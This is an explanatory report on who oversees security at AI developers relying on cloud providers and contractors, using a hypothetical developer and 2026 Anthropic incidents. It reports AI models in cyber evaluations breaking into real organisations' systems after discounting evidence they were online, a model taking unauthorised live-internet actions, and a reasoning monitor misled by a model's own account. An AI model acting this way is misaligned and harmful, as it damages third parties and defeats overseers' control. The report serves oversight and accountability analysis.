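# Who oversees security at AI developers that rely on cloud providers and contractors

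## What the role is and why outsourcing complicates it

AI developers train large AI models and sell access to them, but few own everything the work requires. They rent computers from cloud providers, hire outside firms to test models before release, and buy training data from vendors whose workers write and grade examples by hand. As a result, model weights, unreleased models and customer data pass through buildings, accounts and laptops that belong to other companies. The weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model, are usually a developer's most sensitive possession because anyone who copies them has the model.

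AI developers write security rules, and somebody has to judge whether people follow them. An operator is whoever runs a system or service day to day, whether a team inside the company or a supplier. An operator employed by another company is an outsourced operator. An oversight role belongs to a named person or team that checks whether operators follow the rules and does not run the systems it checks. An overseer's effectiveness depends on security-compliance authority, which is the power to interpret the rules, obtain evidence, declare a breach and have work stopped or corrected. It also depends on independence, which means the party being overseen should not control the overseer's appointment, removal, pay, budget, information or reports.

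### An invented developer and its suppliers

Tarn, a hypothetical AI developer, trains its models on a rented cloud. Before each release, it lets a testing firm use the unreleased model to look for dangerous abilities. Workers at a labelling vendor grade the model's answers year-round. One of Tarn's security rules is that only people it has approved by name may use an unreleased model, and every session must leave a record.

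Inside Tarn's own office the rule is fairly easy to check. The suppliers are harder.

| Supplier | What it controls | What only it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The buildings, the physical machines and the staff who maintain them | Who entered the machine room; what the provider's engineers did on the underlying systems |
| Testing firm | Its testers' laptops, its test machines and their network connections | Which tester used which login; whether a test machine had a route to the open internet |
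| Labelling vendor | Recruitment, identity checks, workplaces and the choice of subcontractors | Whether the person who passed the identity check is the person doing the work |

Tarn has some evidence of its own. It runs the sign-in system for the unreleased model, so it can tell that an account opened a session at nine in the morning, but not who was at the keyboard. If the labelling vendor passes extra work to a subcontractor, Tarn has no contract with that company and depends on a flow-down, a term that binds a supplier's own suppliers to the same security duties. Tarn will mostly learn from the vendor whether the subcontractor honours the term.

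### How a cloud provider and its customer divide the work

Cloud providers publish their own accounts of who secures what. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware and the software layer that divides a physical machine among customers. The customer's duties depend on the service. On a rented virtual server, the customer maintains the operating system, the applications and the firewall settings. With a storage service such as Amazon S3, Amazon also runs the operating system and platform, while the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions. Some duties are shared at different layers. For example, Amazon patches its infrastructure and the customer patches its own operating system. The customer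 "fully inherits" physical and environmental controls, meaning it relies entirely on Amazon for them.

AWS points customers to its control and compliance documents, which they can use to evaluate the controls they inherit. *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, says that customers usually cannot test the security of the underlying infrastructure and advises them to consider third-party assessments and certifications. Customers can run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, but only on their own part of the cloud and within the provider's terms. Tarn's overseer will therefore judge the infrastructure from someone else's report, based on evidence the overseer has not examined. The provider may have commissioned that report and chosen its author.

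The NSA also warns that customers often make the opposite mistake and believe the provider protects more than it does. Cloud platforms carry out a customer's instructions automatically, without anyone at the provider reviewing them, and the provider is not responsible for detecting an intrusion that the customer's own error made possible. If a Tarn engineer opens the storage holding the weights to the wrong group of users, Tarn is at fault and is responsible for noticing the error.

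A break-in at Microsoft in 2023 illustrates what a customer can and cannot find out. In May and June, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that examined major incidents for the US government. The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. They used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open government and business mail.

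The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert that State's security staff had written pointed to the same activity. The alert used a log of mailbox access that was available only to customers who paid for a premium licence, as State did. State's staff could tell that someone was reading the department's mail, some 60,000 messages in all, but they could not determine how because the relevant systems belonged to Microsoft, which did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June.

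Even the supplier lacked the evidence to explain the theft. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported, nine months after the discovery, the company still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had published a post giving a probable root cause. It conceded to the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, and corrected it on 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The case concerns email, and the Board has since recommended that providers include basic audit logs at no extra charge. But what Tarn's overseer can detect may likewise depend on which logs its purchasing staff agreed to pay for.

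### The four powers

Suppose Tarn hears a rumour that two employees of the testing firm are sharing a login. Four things have to happen before anyone can deal with it properly, and different people may have the power to do each.

Someone must decide whether a shared login breaks the rule. Tarn had approved both testers by name, so one could argue that sharing a login was only untidy. One could equally argue that a record doesn't count as a record if it doesn't distinguish between the two testers. If the manager who needs the test results by Friday decides, the shared login may never be treated as a breach.

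Outsourcing also makes evidence harder to get. Tarn has its own sign-in records, but the testing firm holds the shift roster and the laptop logs. An overseer can demand files from a colleague because both work for Tarn, but can demand from a supplier only what the contract provides for. If the contract doesn't include a right to inspect, the overseer can only request access.

The third power is to declare a breach, which means making a formal finding that has consequences, such as a notice to the supplier or a report to the board. Without this power, the overseer can only offer an opinion, which a busy manager may ignore. The fourth power is to stop work, in this case by suspending the shared account until each tester has a separate one.

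The power to stop work varies a good deal by supplier. Tarn controls the testers' accounts, so it can shut them in an afternoon and lose a few days of testing. It could suspend the labelling vendor, but this would cause a delay. Leaving the cloud provider would halt Tarn's own training runs and quite possibly its product, and a provider that knows this has little reason to fear the threat. Smaller measures may be more useful with the cloud provider, such as refusing to place the next model on a service until the provider has answered a question about that service.

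Some regulators outside AI have at least settled who is responsible when a contractor does the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 71.103 Quality assurance organization*, a rule on transporting radioactive material, lets a company delegate its quality-assurance programme to contractors, but the company "shall retain responsibility for the program". The rule's later paragraphs, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 10.71.103 Quality assurance organization*, allow various organisational structures, provided that the people doing the checking have the necessary authority, "organizational freedom" and direct access to the levels of management they need, wherever the regulated work takes place. By that standard, Tarn could pay the testing firm to police its own logins but would still be responsible for the result.

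### What independence consists of

An overseer may formally hold all four powers but hesitate to use them. Much depends on who employs the overseer. An overseer employed by the testing firm risks losing the firm a client by reporting a problem, while one employed by Tarn risks delaying Tarn's own release, so both have a reason to overlook problems. It also matters who appoints and removes the overseer. If the head of model training can replace the overseer, the overseer has a reason to avoid findings against that person.

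Pay can influence an overseer less visibly. If a bonus depends on shipping the model by June, an overseer who orders a stop in May could lose it. A manager who controls the budget can have much the same effect by understaffing the overseer's team. The reporting line determines who reads a finding first and whether that person can soften it before it reaches the board. Independence also requires access to people, systems and records without the permission of those under examination. Finally, the overseer should have no operating duties, since people who run a system and then check it are reviewing their own work.

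A company can grant some of these and withhold others. Tarn might let its overseer speak directly to the board but let the head of training decide the overseer's bonus. Outsourcing damages access most, because Tarn's board cannot give the overseer access to another company's records without a contract or a law.

### The Three Lines Model and the CISO

The best-known scheme for dividing these duties within one organisation is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line runs the business and its controls. The second supplies expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, tests whether the controls work and reports to the board. At Tarn, the engineers who run the training cluster and the manager who deals with the labelling vendor belong to the first line. A specialist who sets security requirements for suppliers and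 reviews their answers belongs to the second.

The first two lines are both part of management, and the IIA said that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. It accepted that a chief risk or compliance officer may report directly to the board, and noted that some regulators require this. Internal audit's independence is much better protected. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, who reports primarily to the board and can meet it without managers present. The board also approves and funds the audit plan. Auditors have unrestricted access to people and data. They make no management decisions and do not give assurance on any activity they run or have recently run.

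That wording comes from a position paper that the institute replaced on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new text keeps the core of the model, has more on accountability and independence, and also covers outsourcing and overlapping duties.

The chief information security officer, or CISO, the executive who usually runs a company's security programme, is difficult to place in the three lines model because the role overlaps the first and second lines. Tarn's CISO chose the sign-in system, decides who gets administrator rights and manages the people who watch for intruders, all of which is first-line work. The same office also writes the security policy and tells the board each quarter that the company complies with it, which is second-line monitoring. The governance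 writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, applies the 2026 definitions to information security and finds that it fits both lines, because it designs and operates controls and also provides expertise and challenge. He concludes that the second line now includes so many functions that the model may no longer explain much.

The IIA allowed companies to blend first- and second-line roles like this, and a small company may have no choice. It becomes a problem when a board treats the CISO's report on the CISO's own controls as independent evidence. Suppose Tarn's CISO approved the testers' shared login last spring as a stopgap. If the CISO then had to rule in the autumn on whether shared logins break the rule, they would also be judging their own earlier decision, and even a scrupulous person is badly placed to do that.

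The model is widely used, but the evidence for it is thin. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and the research he did find covered only internal audit. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, which is encouraging but measures only perception. Schuett also reports objections that second-line staff may be too close to the people pursuing profit, may lack the skill to challenge them, or may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This last problem is more serious when the first line is a supplier with its own lawyers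 and its own customers to reassure.

### Five candidates for the authority

The CISO is the obvious candidate at a company like Tarn because they know the systems, can tell a dangerous lapse from a harmless one, and can cut off an account within minutes.

A separate compliance officer who runs no systems has no earlier technical decisions to defend. The officer can still work closely enough with the engineers to answer questions about the rules as they come up, unlike an auditor who visits once a year.

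Internal audit already has most of the protections that the others would need to negotiate, and it can examine the CISO as readily as it examines a supplier. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes this part of its case, but warns that senior management can capture the auditors.

The supplier may be a reasonable choice to oversee security, even though it would be judging its own work. It has evidence that no customer can see, and its staff can fix a fault at the source before the customer hears about it.

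The fifth candidate is an outside monitor or a government official. Schuett considers external auditors and supervisory authorities even more independent than internal audit. An official may also have legal powers that no contract would give. For US government systems, this official is the authorizing official, who accepts the risk of running a system and can withdraw permission to run it.

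## Anthropic's testing and data-labelling contractors in 2026

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, uses the same kinds of supplier as Tarn. In 2026 it disclosed security failures involving its data-labelling vendors and a testing firm. Anthropic was relying on an automatic filter in its work with the vendors and a sealed test environment in its work with the testing firm. Both safeguards were missing for months before anyone at the company noticed.

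### The evaluations run with Irregular

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can break into computer systems. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, builds some of the environments for these tests. In each one, the model has to find a piece of secret information hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic runs the model without the filters that block harmful requests from ordinary customers, because it wants to measure everything the model can do. The test is therefore safe only if the environment has no connection to the real internet, but some of Irregular's environments were connected to it.

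Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. It found worrying transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

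The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to the live systems of a real organisation, affecting three organisations in total. The most serious case involved login details and a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed either.

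The two companies shared responsibility for the set-up. Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the model that it had no internet access. The model did have access, which Anthropic attributes in one passage to a "misunderstanding" between the companies and in another to a misconfiguration that neither knew about. If the companies misunderstood each other, Irregular may have provided the connection it thought Anthropic wanted, and someone should have settled the specification in writing. The specification may have been fine if a machine was misconfigured, but someone should have tested the machine. Anthropic does not say who at either company made the error or who should have caught it.

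It does list the checks that would have helped: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs as the tests ran, or reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have done the last of these. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs that went wrong each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to intervene.

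In 2023, the State Department detected the intrusion but could not examine the Microsoft systems that would have explained it. Anthropic, by contrast, had the main evidence all along despite outsourcing, because it had the transcripts. Once it looked at them, it found three incidents in about a day. Its accounts don't identify anyone who was responsible for reviewing the transcripts.

### A fourth incident and a different explanation

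In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that was missing from its July count. It was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and came across a set that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Like the others, it occurred in an evaluation that Irregular had built. The company says it missed the transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly and had a large volume of material to search, so it relied on an AI agent.

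Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July, including many from training runs and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence that the list is complete, although Anthropic designed the search and used its own model to judge the results.

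Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By that account, the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

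An operational failure is largely for Anthropic and Irregular to fix together, mostly through better network settings. A fault in the models is Anthropic's alone to fix, and it raises questions about how the company trains a product it sells. Anthropic therefore had an interest in the operational explanation, and outsiders had little to check it against because the company had not yet published any of the transcripts. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself within weeks, but an overseer outside the teams that train and test Claude would have had less reason to offer that explanation before anyone had tested it.

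### Other developers that used Irregular

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was also the outside testing firm in incidents at OpenAI and Meta. The article does not name Google among the developers affected.

When several developers use one supplier, each gets only a partial view of how well the supplier is doing. Anthropic could search its own transcripts but not Meta's. Of the companies involved, only Irregular worked with all three developers, so it was the best placed to notice if the same kind of fault kept recurring, and it had an obvious commercial reason not to advertise the fact. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's public announcement, not because of any warning from the supplier. (Irregular may have had nothing to warn about. Anthropic maintains that neither company knew of the open connection before July.)

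Solving this would require either obliging the supplier to tell every client when one client's test goes wrong or having several developers share a monitor. Making Anthropic's overseer more independent of the company's management would not solve it, because an overseer at one developer has no right to see another developer's records.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which assesses the dangers its models pose and the safeguards against them, described the second failure. It involved what Anthropic calls its human feedback platforms, where vendors' workers talk to the models and rate their answers. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters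 did not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the platforms' traffic but meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed that the blocking was off, so conversations the filters would have picked out never reached a reviewer.

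In effect, Anthropic's software treated vendors' workers as Anthropic staff, although only the vendors had vetted them. The company concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful answers out of a model, would have been enough. Anthropic's experience suggests that someone at the developer should find out how a vendor vets its workers before deciding what they can access.

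The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap, but it does describe the company's response. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

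Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The evidence supports this reasonably well, though people read only 92 of the flagged transcripts and relied on the model to flag the right ones. But having found one gap of this kind in its controls, Anthropic thinks it more likely that there are others it does not know about.

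### Why the February report missed the gap

Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) while the filters were still off. The report missed this because, as Anthropic later wrote, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. The change applies to existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the August document.

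Outside review would not necessarily have helped. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on risks from automated research, which is a different subject. If a list of risks leaves out a supplier, even an independent reviewer working from that list will probably leave it out too. An overseer therefore needs some say over what gets examined.

The August report had no outside review when it appeared. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested one but had not. Anthropic did ask an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, to check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review began by disclosing its own conflict of interest,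 then criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. The exercise was useful, but Anthropic trains the reviewer, chooses what it can see and decides whether to publish the result.

### Contractors who reached a restricted model

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about a different problem on the same platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found that a few of the vendors' workers had used a security flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations.

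The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to a version of Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get the model weights, customer data or access to the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and thought the risk was low. Thezvi agrees that biological misuse is unlikely but worries more that the contractors could have used the model's answers to train a competing model.

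This is a confirmed case of people at a vendor using a restricted model without permission. A second report from the same month is harder to assess. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, published on 21 April 2026, relied on documents and an unnamed source. It reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*, a person working for one of Anthropic's contractors had helped. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, adds that other Anthropic models may have been exposed.

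*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson confirming only that the company was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported at the time that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The month, the model and the involvement of a contractor all match the incident in the Risk Report. But the incidents may be different, since one involved a forum group with an inside helper and the other a few labelling contractors with a key, so neither report should be treated as confirmation of the other.

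In both the labelling and Irregular cases, Anthropic stopped the activity quickly once it knew, but the prompt to look came from outside the company. For a developer in this position, having someone who looks for evidence without waiting for a tip matters more than having a stronger power to stop work.

### The changes Anthropic announced on 31 August

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed the evaluations after drawing up practices and asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. The practices, which Anthropic also follows internally, correspond fairly closely to what went wrong in Irregular's environments.

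| What Anthropic asks of testing partners | What happened in the earlier evaluations |
|---|---|
| Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation | A route to the internet was open and neither company knew |
| Try to break out of the environment beforehand under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved | In at least two incidents the model turned to outside systems after failing to reach its intended target |
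| Tell the model what it may and may not touch, in the form of instructions | The prompt asserted that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
| Monitor each run continuously, alert a person to any violation and end the exercise | Runs continued for many hours, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample afterwards |

When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted scope. This exception needs care, as a recent case shows. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. A letter of 10 August from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the targets as real people and organisations. The institute had given the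 model internet access on purpose, so checking for open connections would not have revealed a problem.

The practices are sensible, but they leave most of the checking to the testing firm, which verifies its own network, tests its own environment and runs its own monitor. In August Anthropic called them "best practices" that partners should follow, and in September it called them requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The August post does not explain who at Anthropic confirms that a partner has complied, whether that person may inspect the partner's records, or what happens to a partner that falls short. An overseer would need to know all three before declaring a breach.

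Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations to detect attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic later tested its new monitors against the earlier incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Automated monitoring can therefore repeat the errors of the model it monitors, which is a good reason for people to examine network records as well.

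Anthropic also described moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of a security programme that mostly came before the incidents, although ITPro presented it as part of the response to them. Anthropic's security team started the programme in early April as a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their usual jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

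The security team had the authority to interrupt research inside Anthropic, but the programme did not cover a testing firm's misconfigured machines. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, since they happened in another company's environment and the models did not need to break out of anything. This is a fair description of Anthropic's own networks but a less convincing account of who was responsible, because Anthropic chose the supplier, provided the models and wrote the prompts. The US nuclear rule on transporting radioactive material would not excuse a company on the grounds Anthropic gives. In its July account, Anthropic comes close to the same position by promising to approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible.

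Anthropic arranged the outside review last. It was still planning the review with METR on 31 August, and the two had signed an agreement by the time of its September post. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, so it cannot end before late October. Any extension needs the consent of both sides, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. These terms give METR good access to evidence about past failures, but they would not help anyone decide next spring whether a testing firm's new environment was safe to use.

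### Representative Casar's criticism

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August asking about the incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said the company had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions.

Casar's main disagreement with Anthropic is over how the incidents came to light. Anthropic emphasises that it found them through a "proactive review" and that the affected organisations had not detected them. Casar replies that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure and that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two sides agree on the dates. The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but Casar has the stronger argument about detection. Thezvi makes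 a similar objection to the August Risk Report, which relies on the assumption that Anthropic's monitoring would detect serious misbehaviour by its models.

Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and complained that it had not fully answered. The fourth incident shows that the question was justified. Anthropic's September post meets some of his other demands. It describes the follow-up experiments in detail, and Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident with it, which lets outsiders check at least part of the company's account. In July Anthropic had said it could not yet release more transcripts because it needed to protect the affected organisations.

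Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He had asked this in his first letter, and wrote that Anthropic's reply had not addressed it. The posts of 30 July and 31 August don't contain an answer either. He also complained that Anthropic had not fully explained its rules for escalating an incident to senior management or for reporting it to the government and the people affected. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

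### Whether the changes created a separate overseer

None of the changes announced on 31 August created an oversight role separate from the teams that commission the testing and labelling. The new classifier alerts "a human", but Anthropic does not say what that person's job is or who manages them. If that person is the engineer who needs the test results, they have a reason to explain the alert away. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who judges compliance with its safety policy, but neither the July nor the August post gives that officer a role in supervising outside testers.

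ITPro has also reported an agreement under which specialists from Accenture, the consulting firm, will work inside Anthropic and monitor its development practices. They would not belong to the teams they monitor, but Accenture would be another of Anthropic's suppliers. If Anthropic can end the arrangement when it dislikes a finding, the specialists will have a reason to soften their criticism. They would also need permission to inspect the systems of a testing firm or a labelling vendor, where the failures of 2026 took place.

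## Anthropic's cloud providers and the officer who judges compliance

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it rents computing power from all three. These cloud providers hold Claude's weights because they run the model on their own machines. The contractors behind the failures of 2026 could use Claude but did not hold its weights.

In November 2025, when Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic's use of cloud providers broke its own security policy. Two Anthropic employees replied, and much of the argument was about whether someone who works for a cloud company can be an "insider" at Anthropic.

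### What Anthropic promised under ASL-3

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted on 14 May 2025, was in force at the time of the dispute. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default and aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 applied once Anthropic could no longer show that a model fell well short of certain dangerous abilities, such as giving someone with a basic scientific education significant help with a biological weapon.

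The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams, internal employees" and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target it and about ten other groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new attacks on unknown flaws.

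Anthropic narrowed this promise in a footnote to "internal employees". It committed to controlling the risk from "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but excluded the risk from "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. Before 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's published version history.

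### The critic's argument

The critic's case had five steps:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Those companies offer Claude from many of their regions, so copies of the weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive could get an espionage team to the machines, for instance by having the access logs altered or a new copy of the model sent to a different machine.
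4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights out of a running machine.
5. Anthropic was therefore exposed to an attacker on its own list, and was in breach of its policy.

One of Anthropic's two possible responses to the criticism was to count the cloud companies among the ten or so excluded groups. The critic thought this probably wouldn't work, because the theft would need no new kind of attack and because so many other organisations are as capable as Amazon or Google that the total would not stay near ten.

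The other possible objection to the argument relied on the footnote. If cloud staff count as insiders, those who can access the machines are sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic never promised to stop. If they count as outsiders, the first step of the argument still holds.

The critic did not expect such a theft, and guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. The critic complained that Anthropic was not keeping a promise it had put in writing, but did not call the company reckless. An overseer has to rule on that kind of complaint even when harm seems unlikely.

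### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's deputy CISO replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. He later added that the May amendment addressed the critic's concern.

The second employee defended a broad meaning of "insider", citing guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency. The employee argued that people with authorised access pose much the same problem whoever employs them. They are hard to defend against, and a company already has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. At this level of capability, the employee worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought theft by a cloud executive would add little to that danger.

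These replies are compatible, but the second makes the first less reassuring. Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere without claiming that they would stop a cloud executive.

The critic replied that the footnote was attached to the words "internal employees", and that Anthropic covered partners' sites in a separate clause on "third-party environments". The critic also estimated that the broad meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

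The employee then narrowed the definition of sophisticated insiders to people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not think that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. The employee had asked around but still did not know why the footnote referred to access to "systems" instead.

The narrower definition makes the exception smaller, but it also revives the charge. A data-centre manager may be able to reach a machine without having permission to access the weights on it. That manager would not count as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would cover a theft by the manager. Anthropic would then need to show that the manager could not get the weights out. The employee guessed that this would be quite difficult, but was not confident.

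### How strong each side's evidence is

Anthropic's wording favours the critic. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version now in force, still lists the company's reasons for the May 2025 amendment. One was that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. Anthropic also separated employees from vendors in its ASL-2 standard, which put vendors under "supply chain" and the insider-risk programme under "workforce".

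The same changelog entry supports the second employee's view of what Anthropic was worried about. According to the entry, the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, than through theft. Anthropic probably never set out to defend against a hostile executive at Amazon, but it didn't say so when it put corporate espionage teams on its list.

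The engineering question is harder to judge from outside. Another participant in the debate pointed to Nitro, the system Amazon runs its cloud servers on. Amazon designed it so that no Amazon employee can access customer data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The critic also noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to keep a model confidential, and inferred that data centres do not yet meet those requirements. This inference is reasonable, though a company may well recommend measures that some of its suppliers already use.

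| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Corporate espionage teams were in scope | Anthropic's published policy |
| Cloud staff were not "insiders" | Inference from the wording, which an Anthropic employee disputed |
| Ordinary data centres hold the weights | Inference from the regions where the cloud companies offer Claude |
| An executive could get a team to the machines | Inference; the critic cited no actual attempt |
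| The team could extract the weights | Contested, and dependent on details that the companies keep private |
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in the cloud | The word of its deputy CISO |

The critic therefore showed that Anthropic's promise was broader than its employees believed, but did not prove a breach. Proof would require evidence from inside the data centres. The critic doubted that Anthropic could see the camera footage or had tamper-proof access logs, and doubted that it could confirm how the machines were wired even with both.

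Anthropic has some contractual protection. It says that companies hosting its data or infrastructure must keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Under a flow-down requirement, suppliers must also apply standards equivalent to its Vendor Code of Conduct across their own supply chains. An overseer can read the reports these terms produce, but Anthropic does not mention a right to inspect the machines or the logs.

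### Who could have settled the dispute

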